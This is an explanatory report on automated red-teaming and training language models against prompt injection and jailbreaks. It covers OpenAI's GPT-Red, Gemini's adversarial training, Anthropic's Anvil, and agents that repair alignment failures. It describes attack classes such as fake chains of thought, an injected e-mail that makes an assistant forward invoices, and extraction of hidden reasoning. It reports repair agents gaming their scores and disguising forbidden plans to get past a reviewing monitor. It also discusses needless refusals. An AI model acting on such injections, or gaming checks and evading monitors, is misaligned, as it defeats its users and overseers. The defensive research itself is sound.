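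The run used about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. OpenAI calls it the largest safety training run ever documented, but doesn't give its processor hours or cost. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, describes a separate automated search for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests. That search used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on A100 chips, an older Nvidia processor.

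### How the attacks reached GPT-5.6

OpenAI finished training GPT-Red first, then used it to generate attacks for GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning, where they were mixed with many other safety and capability tasks. GPT-5.6 therefore trained on fresh attacks from a strong attacker that had stopped learning. Attacker and defender adapt to each other across model generations rather than within a single run, as each new model becomes a harder target for the next attacker.

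OpenAI had already used weaker versions of GPT-Red in the same way. Its paper says it began training models on their attacks with GPT-5.2, but its blog post says GPT-5.3.

OpenAI also kept some attacks out of training for testing. It ranked one set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they succeeded, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also held out one dataset from each area, such as web search, and all of the more complex coding scenarios.

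### What the results measure

OpenAI's main figures look inconsistent because they come from different tests.

| Test | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red compared with people | Scenarios in which the attacker beat GPT-5.1 | GPT-Red 84%, people 13% |
| Rerun of the same challenge | GPT-Red's attempts that succeeded | Below 4% against GPT-5.6 |
| Direct injections | GPT-Red's attempts that succeeded | 0.05% against GPT-5.6 Sol |
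| One class of attack, "fake chain of thought" | Attacks that the model resisted | GPT-5.1 5.2%, GPT-5.6 95.9% |
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks | Attacks that succeeded | Over 90% against GPT-5, under 23% against GPT-5.6 |

**The comparison with people** uses scenarios from a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the model take a harmful action and hide that action from the user. OpenAI built its own copy of the scenarios and had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1 in them.

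The contest was uneven because the human competitors divided their effort among 13 models, and GPT-5.1 was added late and received the fewest attempts. Trial queries also explain part of GPT-Red's lead. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5, which had no training as an attacker, roughly matched the human competitors when it wrote a single attack without testing it, and did much better when it could query the defender. OpenAI adds that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

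There is better evidence that the training itself helped. GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red had the same tools for ten data-theft tasks against a coding assistant. They did about equally well on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stopped making progress while GPT-Red kept finding new attacks. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red also got a live AI agent that ran a vending-machine business in OpenAI's office to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order.

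The rerun used the same scenarios, but with GPT-5.6 as the defender. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports success rates of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. Each rate divides successes by all queries to the defender, so failed attack drafts lower it. At 3.77% per query, at least one of 15 independent queries would succeed about 44% of the time. The direct-injection rate is also per attempt, but it covers different tasks.

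**A fake chain of thought** is planted text that imitates the notes a model writes to itself while reasoning. The model may then treat the attacker's claim as something it has already worked out. The test used an attacker that specialised in this trick. GPT-5.1 had not trained on attacks from a strong automated attacker, but GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, which include fake chains of thought. The huge improvement therefore shows that training can fix a known weakness, but gives less evidence of protection against unfamiliar attacks.

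OpenAI selected the strongest attacks, so they succeed more often than the average attempt. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* reports the figures but does not describe the test further. In the paper's tests on held-out attacks and scenarios, GPT-5.6 resisted between half and 89% of the attacks, so at least 11% succeeded in every test.

### Did GPT-Red cause the improvement?

In small controlled experiments, OpenAI trained a smaller GPT-5 model to resist direct injections from three kinds of attacker: a frozen model, a frozen model with trial queries, and an attacker that kept training alongside the defender. The third kind produced the fastest improvement and the most robust defender on held-out tests. An attacker trained against a fixed defender became good at beating that defender but did worse against others.

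These experiments support the method because they changed the attacker and kept the defender's starting point the same, but they did not test indirect injections or a full production run. The evidence for GPT-5.6 itself is a comparison with earlier models, which also differ in data, abilities and other safety training. Neither the paper nor its appendix reports a control run in which OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 the same way but without GPT-Red's attacks.

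Older tests in the OpenAI system card show why a control run matters. The table gives the share of injections each model resisted. "Connectors" are links to outside services such as e-mail.

| Test | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectors | 64.9% | 97.1% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Search and function calls | 42.3% | 56.8% | 69.7% | 91.0% |

Nearly all the improvement on connectors came between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. If the blog post is right that GPT-Red's precursors entered training only with GPT-5.3, something else caused that improvement. If the paper is right, an early attacker may have helped. The steadier rise on the second test fits OpenAI's explanation better, but other improvements in each new model could also have contributed.

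GPT-Red had less training on content-policy jailbreaks, attacks over several turns, and images. GPT-5.6 Sol was about as resistant to multi-turn jailbreaks as GPT-5.5, even though its resistance to injections improved. If general progress had made the model harder to attack in every way, its jailbreak resistance should have improved too. This rough comparison is some evidence that GPT-Red contributed to the improvement on injections, but OpenAI describes the jailbreak results as directional and was still revising the test.

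GPT-Red probably made GPT-5.6 more resistant to prompt injection, since the controlled experiments and the pattern across attack types both support this. How much of the improvement it caused is unknown.

The training's effect on usefulness is also hard to judge. OpenAI says it tested for over-refusal and that normal capabilities were unaffected, but neither the post nor the paper gives over-refusal figures. Those figures matter because a model could resist injections by ignoring every instruction it finds in a file, including those the user asked it to follow.

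### The next model and an outside test

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) says the company continued to scale up this approach for its next flagship model. Resistance to GPT-Red's indirect injections rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for Astra. Astra also did better than earlier models against multi-turn jailbreaks from attackers that OpenAI had kept out of training.

Gray Swan then tested both models with 1,810 attacks from its 2026 competitions. Averaged over the scenarios, it estimated a 27.0% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol, and an 8.5% chance against Astra. This is useful evidence because people outside OpenAI wrote the attacks. However, Astra's figure is for a version with safeguards enabled, so training may not account for the whole difference.

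In an earlier test by OpenAI, GPT-5.6 resisted all the human-written attacks in a dataset from the 2025 competition, apart from one case that the researchers attributed to a grading error. That result is not directly comparable with the 27.0%, because the newer attacks cover more kinds of task and the newer measure allows repeated attempts. Still, resisting the 2025 attacks did not mean that the model could resist the newer ones.

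Astra's system card also reports that the model refuses fewer harmless requests than GPT-5.6 does. That test covers sensitive or easily misread topics, so it does not show whether the model still follows legitimate instructions in files and web pages.

### Google's earlier work on Gemini

Google put automated attacks into production training more than a year before OpenAI described GPT-Red. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* how they used failures of Gemini 2.0 to help train Gemini 2.5. In a typical scenario, a user asks for a summary of an e-mail containing text planted to make the model send the user's passport number to an attacker.

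The researchers built the training data in three steps:

1. They generated varied conversations with different tools and kinds of private information.
2. They used several automated search methods to find attacks that worked, then generated thousands more from those examples.
3. They produced a safe answer to each attack by adding a warning to the prompt. A separate classifier helped them keep only answers that ignored the attack and completed the user's task.

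The researchers trained Gemini 2.5 on these examples with supervised fine-tuning. They also trained it against attacks with reinforcement learning, which did not need the prepared answers. They included the data in Gemini's ordinary post-training without changing the rest of the process.

To test the result, they ran new searches for attacks on Gemini 2.5 itself, using three methods. TAP repeatedly rewrites an attack and keeps the most promising versions, Actor-Critic uses feedback to improve a written attack, and Beam Search builds strings of odd-looking text. The training data included the e-mail tool but not the calendar tool. The table shows how often the best attack from each search succeeded on new conversations.

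| Search method | E-mail, Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% → 53.6% | 100% → 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% → 40.8% | 96.8% → 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% → 4.2% | 98.6% → 0% |

Attack success fell by about 47 percentage points on average, but very unevenly. After training, attacks using odd-looking strings almost never worked, while an attack in ordinary language still worked 94.6% of the time with the calendar tool. When the researchers replayed a fixed set of attacks made for Gemini 2.0, success fell from 92% to 18%, and they write that this result alone would have led them to overestimate the new model's robustness.

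In the hardest case, adding a warning to the prompt not to reveal private information lowered attack success more than training did. With the warning, TAP's success rate on the calendar task was 10.8% against Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% against Gemini 2.5. The drawback is that users sometimes want the model to share private information with someone they trust. Shi and colleagues recommend combining adversarial training with protections outside the model.

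Google's evidence has the same gap as OpenAI's, because Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 differ in more than their attack training. The researchers observed that models better at following instructions can be easier to attack, and suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater ability limited its improvement against attacks written in ordinary language. They report no noticeable loss of usefulness, citing Gemini 2.5's strong score on a public leaderboard where people compare models' answers.

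Google said that it would improve this training for later models, but the later results reported here come from outside the company. In the 2025 competition, Dziemian and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate of the 13 models, at 8.5% of attempts, and that competitors attacked it successfully in every scenario. The competition does not contradict Google's figures, which cover only data theft and the smaller Flash model. It shows that a model family can go through adversarial training in production and still be easy to attack.

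The organisers later replayed 2,679 successful attacks from the competition. The attacks worked 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against the newer Gemini 3 Pro. Some were included because they had succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the gap may overstate the improvement. The test also does not measure how much Google's attack training contributed.

### Other large developers

Anthropic's models did best in the same competition, with attack success rates of 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% for Haiku 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues found that the model family and its training seemed to matter more than general ability. OpenAI cites Anthropic's safety report on Sonnet 4.5 as an example of using reinforcement learning to reward a model for resisting attacks. Anthropic may therefore have achieved these low rates with a different kind of attack training, but the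 competition results cannot show which part of its training was responsible.

The available figures for the later Claude Opus 4.6 come from testing, not training. According to a Superalign blog post relaying Anthropic's results, an automated attacker called Shade never succeeded in 200 attempts on a restricted coding task. But when the same model operated a computer through its screen, Shade succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

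Meta's researchers have published two of the training loops described earlier, MART and AdvGame, but both were research experiments. OpenAI and Google have given the most detailed accounts of using automated attacks to train released models, but neither has published a control run that would show how much those attacks helped.

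## AI agents that find and repair failures

OpenAI and Google automated the search for attacks, but their researchers still designed the repair, choosing which attacks to include in training, what other data to mix in and which behaviour to reward. A newer approach gives much of this work to an AI agent, a general-purpose model that can search the web and write and run programs. The agent reads test results, proposes a repair, makes training data, trains the model, tests it and uses the outcome to plan its next attempt.

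In self-play, the attacks change from round to round while the training method stays the same. An agent can change the method too, for example by replacing supervised fine-tuning with preference training. Testing each new method requires a separate training run, so most experiments use small models and short runs.

### A3 and its set pipeline

A3, the repair agent that Zhang and colleagues released in March 2026, has only part of this freedom. People laid out the steps in advance, and the agent makes choices within them:

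1. A person supplies one example of unsafe behaviour, and the agent writes a hypothesis about what caused it.
2. The agent proposes variations on the hypothesis, changing at most two things at a time. For each variation, it generates 20 harmful prompts and 20 similar but harmless ones. The failures and needless refusals these produce guide its next proposal.
3. It sets aside about a tenth of the hypotheses, chosen to differ from the rest, as a test on unfamiliar cases.
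4. A second agent fine-tunes the model on the remaining prompts and some ordinary post-training data. After each attempt, it adjusts the mixture and the training settings.

The researchers wanted a failure rate below 5%, a loss of no more than 1% on tests of general ability, and as few needless refusals as possible. One of the faults they used A3 to repair in Qwen2.5-7B was sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong. The repaired model failed on 5.3% of the unfamiliar cases, just above the target. On a sycophancy test from other researchers, the rate fell from 68.0% to 42.0%. The two tests are not directly comparable, but the difference suggests that the repair worked best on cases like those A3 had invented.

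Adapting the data to earlier results seems to have helped. For one family of jailbreaks, the researchers also tried generating ten times as many prompts as they needed and training on the 10% that drew the worst answers. That left a failure rate of 19% on the validation prompts, far higher than that of A3's best models.

Llama 3.1 8B was harder to repair. Training settings chosen by hand for Qwen cut Llama's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, from 46% to 12%. A3 avoided this drop by training on 85% ordinary data, but it reduced sycophancy by only just over two percentage points. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding safety data to the general post-training mixture instead of retraining a finished model, which supports making repairs during ordinary training.

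### Agents that choose the training method

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) let agents choose the training method as well as the data. The paper covers ten failures that public tests already measured, each paired with an open-weight model with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five more agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours or until their scores stopped improving. The researchers call these five "automated alignment researchers". Each attempt ran as follows:

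1. The agent read the survey and the other agents' results and code, then picked a method.
2. It described the method in a short paper before seeing any results, so that it could not adjust the explanation afterwards.
3. A monitor, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, checked the code. It rejected methods that used test data or trained on answers from a stronger model.
4. The approved program trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one H200 GPU, an Nvidia processor for AI work.
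5. A separate evaluator scored the trained model and posted the result for all the agents to see.

The score is the share of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result that training closed. A model that improves from 40% to 70% on a test has closed half the gap. Each failure had three to five tests, and the evaluator combined their scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies n values and takes the nth root. Scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.53 but a geometric mean of 0, so a method had to improve results on every test to score above 0.

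The evaluator also disqualified methods that damaged general knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following, but only when the trained model's 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the original's, so methods that caused smaller losses could pass. The table shows the best result for each failure.

| Failure | What the model did wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploited a flawed measure of the user's goal | 96% |
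| Deception | Gave answers under pressure that contradicted what it knew | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Followed instructions planted in data or tool output | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helped with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | Let a person's demographic group shape the answer | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealed or used personal information improperly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Took covert or harmful actions for needless advantage | 41% |
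| Hallucination | Made claims that the supplied source did not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answered confidently without knowing | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gave in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The agents were trying to raise these test scores. Each failure also had a held-out test, and the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on all ten. The gains held when the researchers used selected methods to train models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, though the largest had only 14 billion parameters.

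The researchers chose those methods using the held-out tests, so a further check with Petri gives cleaner evidence. Petri is an automated auditor that holds conversations designed to draw out bad behaviour. In audits of one, three and five turns, the repaired models did better than the originals on almost every failure. The improvement seems to depend on developing methods against several tests, because methods developed against a single test did not generalise.

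The agents mostly refined known methods. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach from earlier research. Removing the survey of published work lowered the share of the sycophancy gap they closed from 29.4% to 20.7%, while removing internet access made no detectable difference. Each variant ran only once, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests the agents relied heavily on existing human research.

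### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 human researchers to propose methods for the same tests. All had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. For jailbreaks, the best human idea closed 10% of the gap and the agents' best method closed 67%.

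The comparison heavily favored the agents. They saw a score after every attempt, while the human researchers could not revise an idea after seeing how it performed. The agents also made about 150 attempts per failure, compared with one to seven human ideas. If 150 equally good methods were each scored once, with independent random error, the highest score would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations too high.

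The average of 6.4 hours also includes three failures for which no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero. On the other four, the agents took an average of 8.6 hours to outscore the best human idea. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison, and say researchers at leading AI companies might have done better with more time and resources. A fairer comparison would let people test and revise their ideas. The experiment does show that agents can try far more methods than people can, at about $4 an hour in model fees.

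In another experiment, 30 runs that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 that did not. Both groups began with a survey of published research, so this result does not show that human ideas are unnecessary.

Chen and colleagues later renamed the paper *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). The new title corrects an overstatement by dropping "reliably" and limiting the claim to failures that people can already define and measure. In the new abstract, they call the human methods "one-shot" and say the agents "largely" preserved general ability. They had argued in the first version that an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a repair works. In the revision they refer only to "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations", which is fairer because people choose the benchmarks. The main results did not change, and the original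 abstract had already limited its conclusion to well-characterized failures.

### From small models to a production model

Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a model close to release. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. The agent could create training data but not change the training method. The researchers rejected any repair that significantly worsened any of the ten failures, increased needless refusals or made the model more likely to recognise a test.

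In about 60 hours, the agent tried more than 50 repairs. The best repair used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap on Petri, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This comparison probably favours the agent, because it was working to improve the Petri score, while Anthropic's full training had many other aims. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which matters for a developer who wants to make repairs partway through post-training.

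The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes an earlier experiment that gives reason for caution. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 far outperformed two researchers on a problem in which a weak model supervises a stronger one. The agents developed their winning method on small models, and when Anthropic applied it to Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was only 0.5 points and not statistically significant. In the later trial, Sonnet 5 developed its repair on the production model itself, which may be the safer way to use such agents.

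Agents can also cheat, as Chen and colleagues found in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, it disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer or built data that imitated a test's format. Only one case, a lucky rerun, ranked in the top three for the failure it was meant to repair. But Claude Opus 4.8 was both the agent and the reviewer that confirmed the cheating, so it may have missed some cases.

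### A 12-hour repair on one GPU

*Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* (Skye and Eam, 2026), a post on the web forum LessWrong, describes a much smaller experiment, in which an agent worked with one GPU. Skye and Eam started with a version of Google's Gemma 4 12B from which someone had deliberately removed the tendency to refuse requests. They asked the agent, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, to make the model safe again without making it less useful.

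The agent had 12 hours and could test its repairs repeatedly on 338 questions. Skye and Eam withheld another 337 questions until the agent had chosen a final version. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna, graded every answer three times.

The score combined five qualities, including avoiding harmful help, answering harmless requests and giving useful help within the permitted limits. Skye and Eam also ruled out any repair that increased harmful assistance or raised refusals of harmless requests by more than five percentage points, however high its score.

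The agent wrote example conversations and used them for supervised fine-tuning. For each attempt, it trained a new set of extra weights on the same starting model, so the agent could improve only by learning from earlier results, not by training for longer. The version it chose used 1,098 distinct conversations. The table shows the results on the held-out questions.

| Measure | Official Gemma | Refusals removed | After repair |
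|---|---|---|---|
| Combined score | 79.52 | 45.51 | 93.30 |
| Judgments of harmful assistance | 26 of 663 | 470 of 663 | 1 of 663 |
| Judgments of needless refusal | 8 of 348 | 0 of 348 | 25 of 348 |

Harmful assistance fell from 70.9% of judgments to 0.2%, below the official model's 3.9%. But needless refusals rose from zero to 7.2%, exceeding the five-point limit. The repaired model still had the highest combined score, so a developer who looked only at that score would have missed the problem.

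The 663 judgments are also weaker evidence than 663 separate questions would be, because they cover only 221 harmful questions, each graded three times. The 25 needless refusals could come from as few as nine questions. Both sets of questions came from the same two public tests, XSTest and StrongREJECT, so the final check did not cover new kinds of attack. The agent was restoring behaviour that the original Gemma already had, which may be easier than teaching something new.

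Unlike Chen and colleagues, Skye and Eam let GPT, a much stronger model, write the training examples. Some of the improvement may therefore come from copying GPT's behaviour, though a developer who only wants a safer model may not mind.

### Anvil and safeguard classifiers

Anthropic's Anvil, announced in November 2026, mainly looks for failures. It runs many copies of Claude in parallel, and each attacks a model and its safeguard classifiers, adjusting its approach after every reply. The table compares Anvil with human testers, using results from *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 on Anthropic's technical post.

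| Area | Human testers | Anvil |
|---|---|---|
| Biological safeguards, 24 pairs of question and classifier | Best result in none, tied in 1 | Best result in 23, tied in 1 |
| Cybersecurity, 24 pairs of task and model | 2 valid successes in the 22 they tried | 24 successes |
| Requests before the first substantial leak of hidden reasoning | About 102,200 | 435 |

Anvil found serious biological jailbreaks within 24 to 48 hours. In one bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws, testers spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a severe jailbreak for only one of eight questions. In the cybersecurity test, Anvil's first successes took half an hour to three and a half hours. The experts reported 11 successes, but nine relied on a helper model with weaker safeguards or none, so Anthropic did not count those nine.

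Human testers still found a wider variety of strategies. Anthropic used Claude to sort samples of biological attacks into 54 strategies. The testers and Anvil had both found 30 of these, only the testers had found 18, and only Anvil had found six. Anvil's own strategies scored higher, but a company that relied on Anvil alone would have missed a third of the strategies in the samples.

Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) confirms reports that the company met a January 2027 goal early. It lists "World-class internal red-teaming" with a target date of 1 January 2027 and a completion date of 6 October 2026. In a roadmap update of 19 October, Anthropic (2026) explained that the test was whether an automated system's findings would be more substantial overall than those from its bug bounties. The update does not name Anvil, but its figures match Anvil's: eight questions, three generations of classifiers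 and 23 wins out of 24. Anthropic set this test and judged the result itself, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) notes that the company presented no independent validation.

The best-documented use of Anvil in repairs is work on a set of classifiers that stop people from extracting a model's hidden reasoning. Researchers saved 79 test sessions, each pairing a task with a strategy that had worked before. These let them compare versions of a classifier in three hours instead of about a day.

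As the classifiers improved, the share of replayed attacks they missed fell from 31.5% to 0.4%. Anvil could still get through, but it needed about three times as many requests. For Claude Opus 5.5, the number of requests needed for half the sessions to produce a substantial leak rose from 2,631 to 9,003. As with Gemini, testing only with replayed attacks would have overstated the improvement.

According to 智东西, the success rate of attempts to extract hidden reasoning in real traffic also fell, from 18.6% to 8.1% on Claude Opus 5 and from 33.8% to zero on Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic introduced other protections over the same period and does not credit the whole reduction to Anvil.

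### What people still decided

The repair agents took over much of the experimental work in blue teaming. A3 explored how far a failure extended, and Chen and colleagues' agents also selected training methods and wrote the code. Anvil's clearest contribution to repair was faster testing of new safeguards.

People still chose which failures to fix. A3 needs an example of the bad behaviour, and Chen and colleagues supplied both the ten failures and the tests for them. They acknowledge that an agent can't measure its progress on a failure that is too new or too rare to have a test. As one remedy, they propose a tool that turns a few records of a new failure into a realistic test. Some failures may appear only during work that lasts for days, which would give an agent far fewer attempts at a fix than 30-minute training runs do.

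People also defined success and decided how long the agents could search. Chen and colleagues stopped their agents after 48 hours or when progress levelled off, while Zhang and colleagues set target rates for failures and loss of ability. Skye and Eam's agent chose its final version within 12 hours, but that version exceeded their limit on needless refusals. A developer with that result would have to reject the model, pay for more attempts or accept the extra refusals.

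## What a reusable tool would have to contain

Much of the software in an attack-and-defence loop is the same for any model. One part sends attacks to the model and collects its answers, another passes the answers to a judge, and others keep the log and adjust the weights. If developers could install these parts ready-made, they would only have to supply what is specific to their own products.

Research teams already save work by reusing existing tools. For *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) built their experiments at the bank Capital One on PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source red-teaming toolkit, which let them send many requests at once. For *RvB*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) connected an existing hacking agent to an existing agent that repairs programs. A package could save a small developer most of the work of joining such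 parts together and fitting them to its own model.

### The interface, and an e-mail assistant

Suppose a ten-person company sells an assistant that reads a customer's inbox, summarises messages and sends replies. The assistant runs on an open-weight model that the company fine-tunes itself. A package for attacking and retraining the assistant would need eight parts.

| Part | Purpose | In the e-mail assistant |
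|---|---|---|
| Access to the defender | Runs the model on a test case and returns everything it did | A copy of the assistant connected to a simulated inbox |
| Written policy | Sets out whose instructions count | E-mail text is information, unless the user asks the assistant to act on it |
| Attack goals | List the outcomes the attacker tries to cause | Forward invoices to a stranger, or put false bank details in a summary |
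| Permitted edit points | Limit where the attacker may write | The subject and body of one incoming message |
| Judge | Decides whether the attack worked | A program checks the outbox, and a language model reads the summaries |
| Reward | Turns the verdict into a training score | 1 for finishing the user's task safely, otherwise 0 |
| Capability check | Detects lost usefulness | Ordinary inboxes, including e-mails with instructions the user wants followed |
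| Record of attacks | Lets the company repeat and study each failure | The attack, the verdict, and the versions of the assistant, policy and judge |

In one round, the user asks for a summary of the morning's mail. The package pauses the assistant before it opens a message from a supplier, and the attacker rewrites the message to ask that last month's invoices be sent to a new address. The assistant then continues. If the outbox contains a message to the new address, the attacker scores 1 and the assistant 0. If the assistant writes a correct summary and sends nothing, it scores 1 and the attacker 0. If it refuses to summarise the mail, neither side scores.

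The policy is harder to write than it looks. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give OpenAI's rule for conflicting instructions as a formula. They rank instructions by source: the model's provider comes first, then the application's developer, the user, and finally the output of tools, which includes e-mails. Starting from the set of all possible answers, they apply each source's instructions in that order:

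`Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ  if any answer remains;  otherwise  Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁`

Here Cᵢ is the set of answers that satisfy source i, and Bᵢ is the set still allowed after considering source i. If the developer requires replies under 100 words and the user wants French, the assistant writes a short reply in French. If an e-mail then contains an instruction to write 500 words, no answer meets all three requirements, so the assistant ignores the e-mail.

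Read literally, this rule would let the assistant obey the fake supplier, because the user has not forbidden sending invoices. The company needs an explicit higher-ranking rule, such as never sending a document to an address the user has not approved. It also has to decide what the assistant should do when the user says, "Do whatever Maria asks in her e-mail."

A vague rule also weakens the judge. OpenAI describes a task whose rule banned Unicode symbols. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the grading program counted the characters as a violation. OpenAI's attackers commonly exploited ambiguous cases like this, which earn a reward without exposing a real weakness.

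Guo and colleagues reduced such errors by having a language model write each grading program along with a few answers that should pass and a few that should fail. They kept only the tasks whose grader sorted these examples correctly, then reviewed them by hand. The e-mail company could test its own judge in the same way. It could also give the model invented secrets, as Shen and colleagues do in their testing platform, ACEA. The judge could then compare any invoice number in an outgoing message with the planted ones, to distinguish a real leak from a number the model made up.

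A reusable tool should include harmless cases in training as well as in the final check. IH-Challenge includes harmless requests that an attacker has rewritten to look forbidden, such as a request for a password that the instructions describe as not confidential. When Guo and colleagues left these requests out of training, the model's score for resisting attacks rose slightly, from 0.941 to 0.957. But its score for avoiding over-refusal fell from 0.950 to 0.831, and its score for helpfulness on safety-related questions from 0.773 to 0.613.

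The record should show what stopped each attack. In a 30-round test, Shen and colleagues used a deliberately minimal defence that blocked nothing, while the model behind it refused every attack. A simple count still gave the defence a 100% success rate. If the e-mail company uses both a retrained model and a filter, it needs this detail to know which one is working.

### Three depths of integration

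The company could use the package to test the assistant, to produce training data, or to attack the assistant while it trains. Each use requires more access and engineering than the one before.

| Use | What the package produces | Access needed | Engineering needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test before release | A list of successful attacks | Permission to run the finished assistant | A simulated inbox, attack goals and a judge |
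| Generator of training data | Attacks paired with good answers | The same, and a way to fine-tune the model | Producing and checking the answers, then mixing them with ordinary data |
| Live training environment | New attacks on the current version of the model | Control of the weights, or a training service that accepts custom tasks and rewards | Running attacker, defender and judge during training, with a fresh inbox for each attempt |

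A company that rents a model through an API can run the tests, but it can use the training data only if the provider offers fine-tuning. The company in the example controls its model's weights, so all three uses are available to it.

Training data can come from programs instead of an attacker. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) describes a method that pairs two text-processing instructions and runs a small Python program for each to produce the two possible answers. If the higher-ranking instruction is to put a sentence in capitals and the lower-ranking one is to reverse it, preference training can then favour the answer in capitals. This method also removes the need for a judge, but it works only for instructions that a program can carry out.

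IH-Challenge shows how a live environment works. Each task contains a high-ranking instruction, an empty slot for the attack and a grading program. During training, an attacker model without safety restrictions refines its message through trial queries to the current defender, as GPT-Red does. The program puts the final message in the slot, samples several answers from the defender and rewards those that pass. The attacker's weights never change, but its attacks get harder because it tests them against an improving defender.

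Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini this way, mixing in some ordinary capability tasks. Its average score on 16 tests of following the ranking rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. They also paid 127 people to attack the model and revise their attempts. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of their tasks before the training and 11.7% after it, although they made more attempts per task against the trained model (52 on average, compared with 33).

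Resistance to prompt injection rose from 44% to 100% on a fixed set of attacks made by OpenAI, but only from 88% to 91% on CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark. The trained model also did slightly worse in ordinary conversation. Its win rate against OpenAI's older o1 model fell from 71% to 66%, and a score for matching users' preferred style fell from 0.46 to 0.40. Even if its tasks are well designed, the e-mail company should expect similar side effects and test for them.

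### Where existing tools stop

Most ready-made tools are for testing. PyRIT and Promptfoo automate attacks on a model or application. Nvidia's open-source scanner, garak, runs a library of known attacks. Anthropic has released Petri, the automated auditor described earlier, and Bloom, which writes test scenarios for a behaviour that the researcher specifies. The table shows how much of the e-mail company's work these and other tools would do.

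| Tool | What it offers | What the company would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| PyRIT, garak, Promptfoo | Tests | Good answers to the failed cases, and retraining |
| Petri, Bloom | Tests of behaviour in longer scenarios | The same |
| Red Hat's pipeline | Tests and a filter | Retraining |
| ACEA | Contests between an attacker and a defence | Retraining |
| IH-Challenge | Tasks and graders for live training | An attacker, training software and e-mail tasks |
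| Code from self-play research | Joint training of attacker and defender | A simulated inbox, e-mail tools and edit points |
| General reinforcement-learning libraries | Software for changing the weights | The policy, attacks, judge and reward |

Red Hat, a business software company, has gone furthest in making the tests easy to run. A single request starts a job that generates attack data, runs a test program based on garak and checks how well a set of filters protects the model. Red Hat says teams can do this without deep security expertise in each component. But the process it describes ends with filtering and monitoring, and has no step that retrains the model.

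ACEA comes closest to a common interface. An attacker or defence written in any programming language can join by answering a few standard web requests. The attacker answers one request with an attack, the defence answers another by deciding whether to block it, and an optional third lets the defence edit the model's answer. Before the contest starts, ACEA checks that each participant responds correctly. Participants can use hints from earlier rounds, but ACEA does not change any model's weights.

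The self-play methods described earlier do change the weights, but Shen and colleagues point out that this ties the methods to particular models and rules out models whose weights are unavailable. Most of the methods were also built for conversations, so their code would not provide the simulated inbox or check what the assistant had sent.

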